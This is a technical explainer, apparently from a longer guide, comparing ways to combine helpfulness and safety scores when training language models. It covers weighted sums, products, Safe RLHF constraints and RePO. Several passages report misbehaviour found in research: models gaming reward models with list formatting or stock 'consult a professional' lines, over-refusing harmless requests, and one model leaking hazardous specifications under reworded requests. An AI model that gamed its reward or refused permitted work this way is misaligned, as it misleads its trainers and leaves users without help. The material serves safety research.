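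Developers need to recheck the limits during training, because the assistant's answers change and so do their scores. Some methods adjust the weight automatically to keep harm below a target. In OpenAI's experiments, changing the ratio of hard-refusal to comply prompts also clearly shifted the balance between safety and refusals, so a developer who changes the weights and the prompts together won't know which change had the effect.

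If the safety weight is too low, harmful answers become more common while false refusals stay rare. In the training logs, the helpfulness score rises as the raw safety score falls. If the weight is too high, the assistant refuses more harmless requests, and beyond some point raising the weight hardly reduces harmful answers.

If harmful answers and false refusals are both too common, changing the weight will mostly reduce one by increasing the other. Meta's assistant had both problems even before the reaction model had any weight, with 11.4% harmful answers and 14.9% false refusals on the respective test sets. If raising the safety weight doesn't reduce a particular kind of harmful answer, the safety model is probably failing to recognize it, and more weight will only give the model's mistakes more influence.

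## Multiplying the scores

In a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for harm. Multiplying the scores makes the value of each one depend on the other:

reward = helpfulness × safety

If either score is zero, the reward is zero, however high the other score is. Multiplication requires scores that can't be negative, because two negative scores have a positive product. For example, an answer with raw scores of −2 and −3 would get a reward of 6. Developers who multiply therefore use scores between 0 and 1.

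When the two scores are multiplied, doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. But the zero point matters. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Their products are 0.18 and 0.24, so the second wins. If the safety model rated every answer 0.2 higher, the products would be 0.36 and 0.30, and the first would win. A developer who multiplies therefore needs a safety score whose zero means "unacceptable", which a purely pairwise loss doesn't provide. If the scores are added instead, shifting every safety score by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, but rescaling them can.

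### How the training signal changes

Multiplying the scores makes the gain from extra safety proportional to helpfulness, and vice versa. In an unweighted sum, 0.1 more safety always adds 0.1 to the reward.

| Helpfulness | Safety | Sum: gain from 0.1 more of either | Product: gain from 0.1 more safety | Product: gain from 0.1 more helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
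| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

When the two scores are multiplied, raising the lower one increases the combined score more than raising the higher one by the same amount. For example, a useful but harmful answer gains more from becoming safer than from becoming more helpful. When both scores are low, improving only one barely raises the combined score.

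The training signal disappears when every sampled answer has a product of zero. Suppose half the answers to a harmful request are dangerous instructions with a safety score of 0, and the other half are bare refusals with a helpfulness score of 0. All the rewards are equal, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the policy doesn't learn to prefer the refusals. A sum with enough weight on safety would give the refusals a higher reward. For a product to do the same, the developer has to give refusals a helpfulness score above zero.

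### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 gives refusals that credit. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a replacement for training models to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. An earlier model, o3, had shown the weakness of that approach. It gave exact electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away when a user phrased the request like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

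Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. It has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model reads each request together with OpenAI's written safety policy. It then answers directly, gives only general guidance, or refuses with a reason and alternatives. OpenAI filters out unsafe answers, removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
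2. In reinforcement learning, two reward models read the request and the final answer. The reward is r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1.

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor violation. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does well at either doing what the user asked (direct help) or supporting the user's well-being and goals with useful alternatives or a clearly explained refusal (indirect help).

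OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior to fit this approach. The test is now whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of common car-theft methods but not detailed instructions. If the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse to give information that would otherwise be allowed.

The table applies the reward to three possible answers to the pyrotechnics request. The scores are invented, and the sum weights them equally.

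| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the specifications | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Gives a safe overview and points to manuals and safety standards | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.67 |

The safe overview scores highest under both rules, mostly because the helpfulness score includes indirect help. If it included only direct help, the overview's helpfulness might be 0.20 instead of 0.70. Its lead over the full specifications would shrink from 0.57 to about 0.10 under the product, and from 0.60 to 0.10 under the sum. In this example, the definition of helpfulness affects the lead far more than the choice between adding and multiplying does.

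The product also ranks the dangerous answer above the bare refusal, so training would favor the specifications if the policy never produced the overview. On OpenAI's scale, a severe violation should get exactly 0, which would put the refusal ahead. Multiplying the scores therefore relies on the safety model scoring dangerous answers at or very near zero.

Multiplying the scores also does not impose a strict safety limit. If the safety model misclassified the full specifications as a minor violation and scored them above 0.70, they would rank above the overview.

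### Evidence from the controlled pair

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Everything else was the same, including the amount of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behavior. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

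The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers, it scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. The model was trained with a reward for the same kinds of indirect help.

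The one small regression was on malicious prompts about illicit behavior, where the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, because the model's unsafe answers were less severe overall. The reward may have contributed, since it encourages the model to offer something useful even when a plain refusal would be safer.

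Human reviewers also compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. The second pair of models in the table are both released models, which also differ in size, data and general ability.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe or borderline safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
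| Judged more helpful than the other | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, the remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model when asked which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm. These judgments are stronger evidence than the automatic grades because the reviewers used their own standards.

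In a separate test of 620 biology prompts, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness. This is encouraging for a subject in which the same facts can be used for research or an attack.

The experiment compares two whole training methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also had different fine-tuning examples, a graded safety score and credit for indirect help. To isolate the effect of multiplication, Yuan and colleagues would have needed a third model trained on the same examples and the same two scores, but with the scores added, and they did not report one.

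### Safe completions in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

OpenAI used the method for both the reasoning and chat models of GPT-5, according to its post *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which presents the method as the next step after Rule Based Rewards. Two system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models, show how the term has developed since.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses a measure called "not unsafe", the share of answers that don't break the relevant policy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts its main safety tests under the heading "Safe Completions" and calls the measure the "safe completion rate". Despite its name, this rate doesn't measure helpfulness, so a bare refusal counts as a safe completion. OpenAI reports unnecessary refusals separately.

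Both cards include the same tests on biology prompts:

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, safe answers | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use, safe answers | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign, not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer benign requests than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe. GPT-6 Astra was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused slightly more benign requests. On OpenAI's broader tests, Astra improved on both safety and helpfulness.

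OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for biology, which it can switch on in high-risk situations. With that boundary, the safe completion rate was 97.7%. The method can therefore support more than one safety standard in the same model.

The cards describe the data, safety boundaries and jailbreak resistance involved in safety training, but they don't explain how OpenAI combines scores. Safe completion remains OpenAI's stated aim, but OpenAI may no longer multiply h by s. Astra's gains could also come from its new training against jailbreaks or its greater general ability.

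### Adding logarithms of probabilities

A developer can also add the logarithms of two scores, h and s, instead of multiplying the scores. This ranks answers in the same order, because log(h × s) = log h + log s. The log-sigmoid rule of Wang and colleagues uses this idea.

If "good" on a standard means preferred to the reference answer, the sum of the two log-sigmoids is

log σ(r_h − ref_h) + log σ(r_s − ref_s) = log [P(good on helpfulness) × P(good on safety)]

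If the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on both. For example, an answer with a 90% chance of being good on each has an 81% chance of being good on both. The judgments may not be fully independent, since a person who finds an answer offensive may also rate it as less helpful, and annotators in the Safe RLHF project struggled to judge the two qualities separately.

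Wang and colleagues derive the rule from the KL-penalized objective. For a penalty weight β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_start(answer) × P(good on both)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is exactly the distribution of the starting model's answers if only the good ones were kept. An answer with no chance of being good has zero probability. If the reward were the plain product, the second factor would instead be e^(product/β). With β = 1, that factor would be about 37% as large for an answer with a product of 0 as for one with a product of 1. A smaller β would lower this ratio, but never to zero.

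The logarithm also restores the training signal for very poor answers. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being good on each standard. If its raw safety score rises slightly, the sum of log-sigmoids rises by 98% of that increase, but the product of the two probabilities rises by only 0.04% of that increase.

The log-sigmoid's training signal weakens at high scores. When an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on the raw score with β = 1 makes the answer about 10 times as likely relative to the starting model. Training on the log-sigmoid makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Log-sigmoid training therefore puts little pressure on the policy to improve answers that are already good, or to exploit the reward model's errors on them.

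The choice of reference answers takes the place of weights. With a low reference for safety, most answers soon count as safe enough and training concentrates on helpfulness, while a high reference makes training push for safer answers for longer.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, at several KL penalty strengths. They also tried best-of-K selection with up to 191 answers per prompt.

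For comparison, they used a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried nine weights and kept the best one for each method, which was equal weighting for best-of-K and 0.6 on helpfulness for PPO. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, which they had not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both standards.

The log-sigmoids produced more successes than the weighted sum with both best-of-K and PPO. Best-of-K and PPO runs that stay close to the starting model offer little opportunity to exploit a reward model, so the gains in those cases suggest that asking for both qualities at once helped in itself. In PPO runs that moved further from the starting model, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap became much larger.

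In separate runs with a single reward, the log-sigmoid also reduced how often the policy raised its score by formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the rule were necessary. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score.

The result is good evidence against summing raw scores, but the test favored the new rule because it defined success as being good on both standards, which is almost exactly what the log-sigmoids reward. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the two smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The PPO runs used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset, so they are weaker evidence of how the policy would respond to openly harmful requests.

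### A product in place of a threshold

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* that the product of the two scores can approximate a threshold rule such as Llama 2's if both scores share a scale, and that maximizing the product has the same effect as maximizing the lower score. The invented answers in the table test both claims for an untagged prompt, using Llama 2's threshold of 0.15.

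| Safety | Helpfulness | Threshold rule | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The approximation works when the answer is almost perfectly safe, or when it falls below the threshold but is very helpful. It is inaccurate just above the threshold, where the threshold rule's score jumps but the product barely changes. The threshold rule ranks the answer with a safety score of 0.16 first, but the product ranks it far below the almost perfectly safe one.

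The claim about the lower score is also only roughly true. For scores between 0 and 1, the product lies between the square of the lower score and the lower score. But the two rules can still rank answers differently. Here, multiplying ranks the answer with scores of 0.99 and 0.50 above the one with 0.60 on both, and using the lower score reverses that order.

Multiplying the scores is therefore a different rule from Llama 2's, not a smoother version of it. Multiplication may have an advantage, because small errors in the safety score no longer cause large jumps in the reward.

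### Training on pairs without reward models

Zhang and colleagues use the product to derive a supervised method, Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO), that needs no reward models. Each training pair has a label for which answer is more helpful and a label for whether each answer is safe. Together these determine a target:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
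| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

Training raises the probability of the more helpful answer relative to the other when the target is positive, and lowers it when the target is negative. When both answers are unsafe, training favors the less helpful one, because detailed harmful instructions are worse than vague ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

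(safety + a) × (helpfulness + 0.5)

Here safety is the probability that the answer is safe, and helpfulness is the probability that it is more helpful than another answer from the policy. The added constants stop a zero in one factor from canceling the other. In the basic version, a is the average safety of the policy's answers to the prompt.

That choice can defeat the purpose of multiplying, because an unsafe answer can still score higher than a safe one. Suppose the average safety is 0.8. An unsafe answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, while a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.1 scores 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08.

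The targets in the table avoid this problem because they are 0.5 lower than those of the basic version. Under Zhang and colleagues' general formula for the constants, this changes a from 0.8 to −0.2. The unsafe answer then gets a reward of −0.28 and the safe one 0.48. Every unsafe answer gets a negative reward, and the more helpful the answer is, the lower its reward. In their experiments, this shift raised the share of harmless answers from 92.9% to 95.2%.

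They tested the method on Mistral-7B with a mixture of helpfulness and safety data. The first column of results shows how often the trained model beat a reference model on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. The second shows the share of harmless answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful ones. IPO, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs.

| Training | AlpacaEval wins | Harmless answers |
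|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, mixed data | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, mixed data | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 10.8% | 64.9% |
| BFPO, mixed data | 13.3% | 95.2% |

The weighted sum's poor result is weak evidence about sums in general. For that run, Zhang and colleagues took both scores from a single public reward model, and they suspect that its scores didn't distinguish the answers well enough. IPO is the fairer comparison because it also uses supervised training on the same mixture. BFPO matched IPO's helpfulness and cut the rate of harmful answers from 10.2% to 4.8%. But BFPO also used a separate safety label for each answer, so the improvement may come as much from the labels as from the product. The experiments did not measure false refusals, so part of the safety gain could come from refusing more often.

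## Treating safety as a constraint with a learned weight

With a weighted sum, the developer picks the safety weight before training and finds out afterward how harmful the assistant still is. In Safe RLHF, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the weight to meet it.

### From a limit to a weight

Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have kept the cost of every possible answer at or below zero, which marks the border between safe and unsafe on their cost model's scale. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

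maximize average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The reward here is the helpfulness score, and both averages cover the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The Lagrangian method combines the goal and the limit in one expression:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy meets the limit, L is lowest when the second term is zero, which leaves only the average reward. The policy with the highest L under the worst possible λ is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

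For any given λ, the policy trains on reward − λ × cost, which is an ordinary weighted sum. At the solution, λ is also the rate at which the best achievable reward, after the KL penalty, rises as the safety limit is loosened. If λ is 0.6, loosening the limit by 0.1 would raise that reward by about 0.06. If the most helpful policy already meets the limit, λ is zero.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the right value. They used this search to set λ for best-of-K selection, without training the policy. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a value of 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Training with Safe RLHF still gave the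 best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods they compared.

### The training loop

Safe RLHF has to find λ while the policy is changing. Each pass has four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The helpfulness model gives each answer a reward, and the cost model gives it a cost.
3. PPO updates the policy on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ), using one value function for reward and another for cost.
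4. λ rises if a moving average of the cost is above the limit, and falls if it is below.

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which answer scores higher, but it keeps the updates from growing with λ. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, while cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4. Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, so its strength doesn't depend on λ.

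The rule for the fourth step is

new λ = λ × e^(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

where α is a step size. Suppose the limit is zero, λ starts at 0.5 and α is 0.4, ten times the value Dai and colleagues used in their last two rounds. The policy has two possible answers to a request. The harmful one has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and the safe one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. They tie at λ = 0.6.

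| Update | Share of harmful answers | Average cost | λ | Score, harmful answer | Score, safe answer | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Second | 60% | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 1.16 |

The first update still favors the harmful answer, so the example assumes that its share grows to 60%. By the second update, λ has passed 0.6 and training favors the safe answer. λ keeps rising until the share of harmful answers falls to 20%, where the average cost is zero. If the share then dropped to 10%, the average cost would be −0.5 and λ would fall from 1.16 to 0.92.

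### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran this procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B and retraining the reward and cost models on new comparisons in each round. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, which left a margin below the border between safe and unsafe responses.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

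Both qualities improved greatly, but the gains reflect three rounds of new data as well as the learned weight. The test prompts were mostly about safety, and the experiment did not measure false refusals.

A comparison with fixed weights isolates the role of λ better. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare them with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF still did better.

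In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to the same best policy. Safe RLHF may have done better because changing the weight during training helps, or because the best fixed weight lay between those tested. Either way, it avoided training seven assistants to find a good weight.

### An average can hide unsafe answers

Suppose three answers have costs of −3, −3 and 5. Their average is −0.33, which meets a limit of zero even though one of the three answers is unsafe. That average would exceed a limit of −3, but costs of −10, −10 and 5 average −5 and would meet it.

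*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The paper demonstrates it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make the model safer.

Using an average also rewards the policy for making safe answers even more cautious, which lowers the average without fixing any unsafe answers. An assistant could then become too restrictive on some prompts while remaining harmful on others.

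Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) counts only positive costs:

penalty = λ × average of max(cost, 0)

In the example, the average of 0, 0 and 5 is 1.67, so the two safe answers can't offset the unsafe one. Peng and colleagues apply the rule by splitting each batch, training the policy on helpfulness alone for safe answers and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a set maximum, and it never falls.

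The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO variant that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The average costs and one safety rate came from the cost model, and the other safety rate came from GPT-4 on a different set of prompts.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
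| Alpaca-7B, before training | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

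The Safe RLHF version of Llama illustrates the objection. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO was the safest method for both starting models and did not reduce helpfulness.

The Llama results are the better comparison because, for Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other teams had trained and released. The cost model also supplied the training signal, which may be why safety rates measured with it are more than 20 points higher than those measured with GPT-4. Unlike Safe RLHF, RePO ignores negative costs and never lowers λ, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

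RePO depends more on the cost model's accuracy for individual answers than a constraint on average cost does. Suppose an answer's true cost is −0.5 and the model's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The errors cancel in the average cost, which stays at −0.5. RePO counts negative costs as zero, so its average is 0.25 and it penalizes a safe answer. Consistent errors harm both methods. If the cost model gives a dangerous type of answer a negative cost, RePO trains the policy on that answer's helpfulness alone.

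*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead limits the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of answers above that level should be no larger than for a reference policy. The method's answers were more harmless than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. However, the choice of reference policy determines how much harm is acceptable.

### A safety test before release

Even an average limit is uncertain, because a developer can only estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. During training, they add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the policy aims for a margin below the limit. They then compute an upper bound from its answers to the held-out prompts:

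upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of answers, and t depends on the accepted risk of error. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With an accepted risk of 10%, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose the policy gives 4,000 answers in the test, two-thirds with a cost of −3 and one-third with a cost of 5. With a 10% risk, t is about 1.28 and the upper bound on the average cost is −0.26. The policy therefore passes a limit of zero even though a third of its answers are unsafe.

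In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the high-confidence method never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. In another test, the researchers trained one Llama model per method at each of five limits. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. GPT-4 rated the high-confidence model's answers more helpful in 55 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30.

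The proof defines harm by the cost model's scores. If the model underestimates every cost by 1, a policy with a measured average of −0.5 has a true average of 0.5, and testing on more prompts won't reveal the error. This kind of error is a particular risk here because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model with the pairwise loss alone, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in the test, which is unlikely if some are looking for jailbreaks.

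### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, stop adjusting λ altogether. Their policy maximizes

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with a fixed λ. Unlike RePO's penalty, this one applies to the average, so it is zero whenever the policy meets the limit on average.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. A larger violation would incur a penalty greater than R, which is more than the policy could gain. If rewards can be negative, R has to be the full range from lowest to highest. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. In their experiments, they chose a moderate λ by trial, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the assistants they trained. The guarantee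 also requires training to find the best policy, which PPO can't ensure.

They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, which gives each answer a cost from 0 to 1. This reduces the averaging problem, because a safe answer can't have a large negative cost. Three answers with costs of 0, 0 and 1 average 0.33, which is well above a limit of 0.05. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe answers.

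Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's original cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" instead of meaning. It rated 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF assistant as safe. The new classifier rated 786 of the same answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. But Peng and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 90.6% of a Safe RLHF assistant's answers as safe. Different prompts could explain part of this gap, but it is so large that the two teams may also have used different versions of the model or interpreted its scores differently.

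People compared the finished assistants' responses to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new assistant beat Safe RLHF in 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Both the penalty and the cost model had changed, so this modest lead doesn't show that a fixed penalty is better than a learned λ.

### Does the loop settle?

The usual convergence proofs for methods like Safe RLHF apply to the average over all updates, but developers release the policy from the last one. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) analyze a simplified linear problem in which each update multiplies the distance from the solution by at least √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the policy and λ affect each other. This factor is always above 1, so the policy and λ spiral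 away from the solution.

They also tested a case with two possible answers, in which the best policy gives the less safe one 30% of the time. The ordinary loop kept oscillating, while their "optimistic" version settled at the solution. The optimistic version anticipates the next change. For λ, it replaces the current excess cost with

2 × current excess − previous excess

If the average cost was 3 points above the limit and is now 2 points above, this gives 1, so λ rises more slowly while the policy is improving.

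On Alpaca-7B, with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, the optimistic version met the limit and the ordinary loop was less safe. But Li, Ju and Shroff chose step sizes to make the ordinary loop unstable. Their step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original Safe RLHF runs. The test therefore shows that the correction helps when λ changes too quickly, but it does not show that ordinary runs need it.

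The proof assumes that scores are bounded and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. For a neural network, it shows only that training ends near the solution. It also assumes the cost model is correct, so if the cost model is wrong, training would reliably settle on the wrong policy.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use human judgments directly, without a reward or cost model. For their faster method, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit each include a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so quadrupling the updates halves that part. The remaining error comes from limited feedback and from cutting interactions short.

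The method instead makes its accuracy assumption about the evaluators. It requires many of them for each question and a known relationship between differences in harm and the probability of each choice. Liu, Kline and Wei tested it only in a simulation with 10 states and 4 actions, using up to 256 simulated evaluators per question. Asking that many people at every update would be impractical for a language model. The proof again covers averages over updates, not the final policy.

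### Signs of a badly tuned λ

Developers can recognize three common problems by logging λ, the raw reward, the average cost and the share of answers with a positive cost.

The average cost and λ can oscillate during training. When the cost rises above the limit, λ increases until the cost is well below it, and then λ decreases until the cost rises again. Helpfulness moves in the opposite direction to λ, so the quality of the final assistant depends on when training stops. A smaller step size for λ usually helps, and the optimistic correction may too. A long moving average of the cost can make the swings worse, because λ then responds to costs from earlier versions of the policy.

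The assistant is becoming too quick to refuse if λ stays high or keeps rising while the raw reward falls and more harmless requests are declined. At λ = 19, cost has 95% of the weight, which leaves 5% for helpfulness. The limit may be too strict, or the cost model may be flagging harmless answers. Someone should read a sample of the answers with positive costs before changing λ. If most of them are safe, the cost model should be corrected instead, because lowering λ would also weaken the penalty on harmful answers.

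If the average cost stays below the limit, λ shrinks toward zero and the policy trains almost entirely on helpfulness. This is correct if the answers are safe, but averaging over different kinds of prompts can hide harm. If 90% of prompts are ordinary and have an average cost of −5, and the other 10% are harmful and have an average cost of 20, the overall average is −2.5. A separate limit and λ for harmful prompts would reveal the problem, as would counting only positive costs.

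Safe RLHF's update rule also makes a very small λ slow to recover, because each change in λ depends on its current size. With α = 0.04, a λ of 0.01 and an average cost 5 points above the limit, λ would take about 250 updates to double. A developer can avoid this delay by setting a minimum for λ, but this leaves a slight safety penalty in place when none is needed.

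## Comparing the rules on the same five answers

The comparison below applies all these rules to the same five answers, using the scores Meta published for the comedy-roast request. The calculations are new, and nobody has trained an assistant to test them.

Touvron and colleagues printed six answers to the request and scored five of them. Answers A and B are the insulting jokes, C objects and then offers gentler jokes, and D and E refuse. Each came from a different version of the assistant, so they probably vary more than answers sampled from a single policy would.

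| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 | B |
| Safety score alone (tagged prompt) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | D |
| Untagged prompt, gate at 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 | B |
| Untagged prompt, gate at 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 | C |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.31 | C |
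| Sum of whitened scores | −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.47 | −0.05 | −0.33 | C |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.35 | C |
| Constraint, λ = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 | B |
| Constraint, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.81 | C |
| Constraint, λ = 3 | −0.70 | −0.30 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.67 | D |

The gates follow Llama 2's rule, in which an answer that fails receives its safety score as its combined score. Meta also took the logit of the selected score and whitened it, but neither step changes the order within a row.

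The choice of rule matters less here than the rule's settings. With the gate's threshold at 0.15, an insulting answer wins because its safety score is 0.03 higher. Raising the threshold to 0.20 makes C win. The constraint rule picks an insult, the gentler jokes or a refusal, depending on λ.

### Why whitening helps the insults

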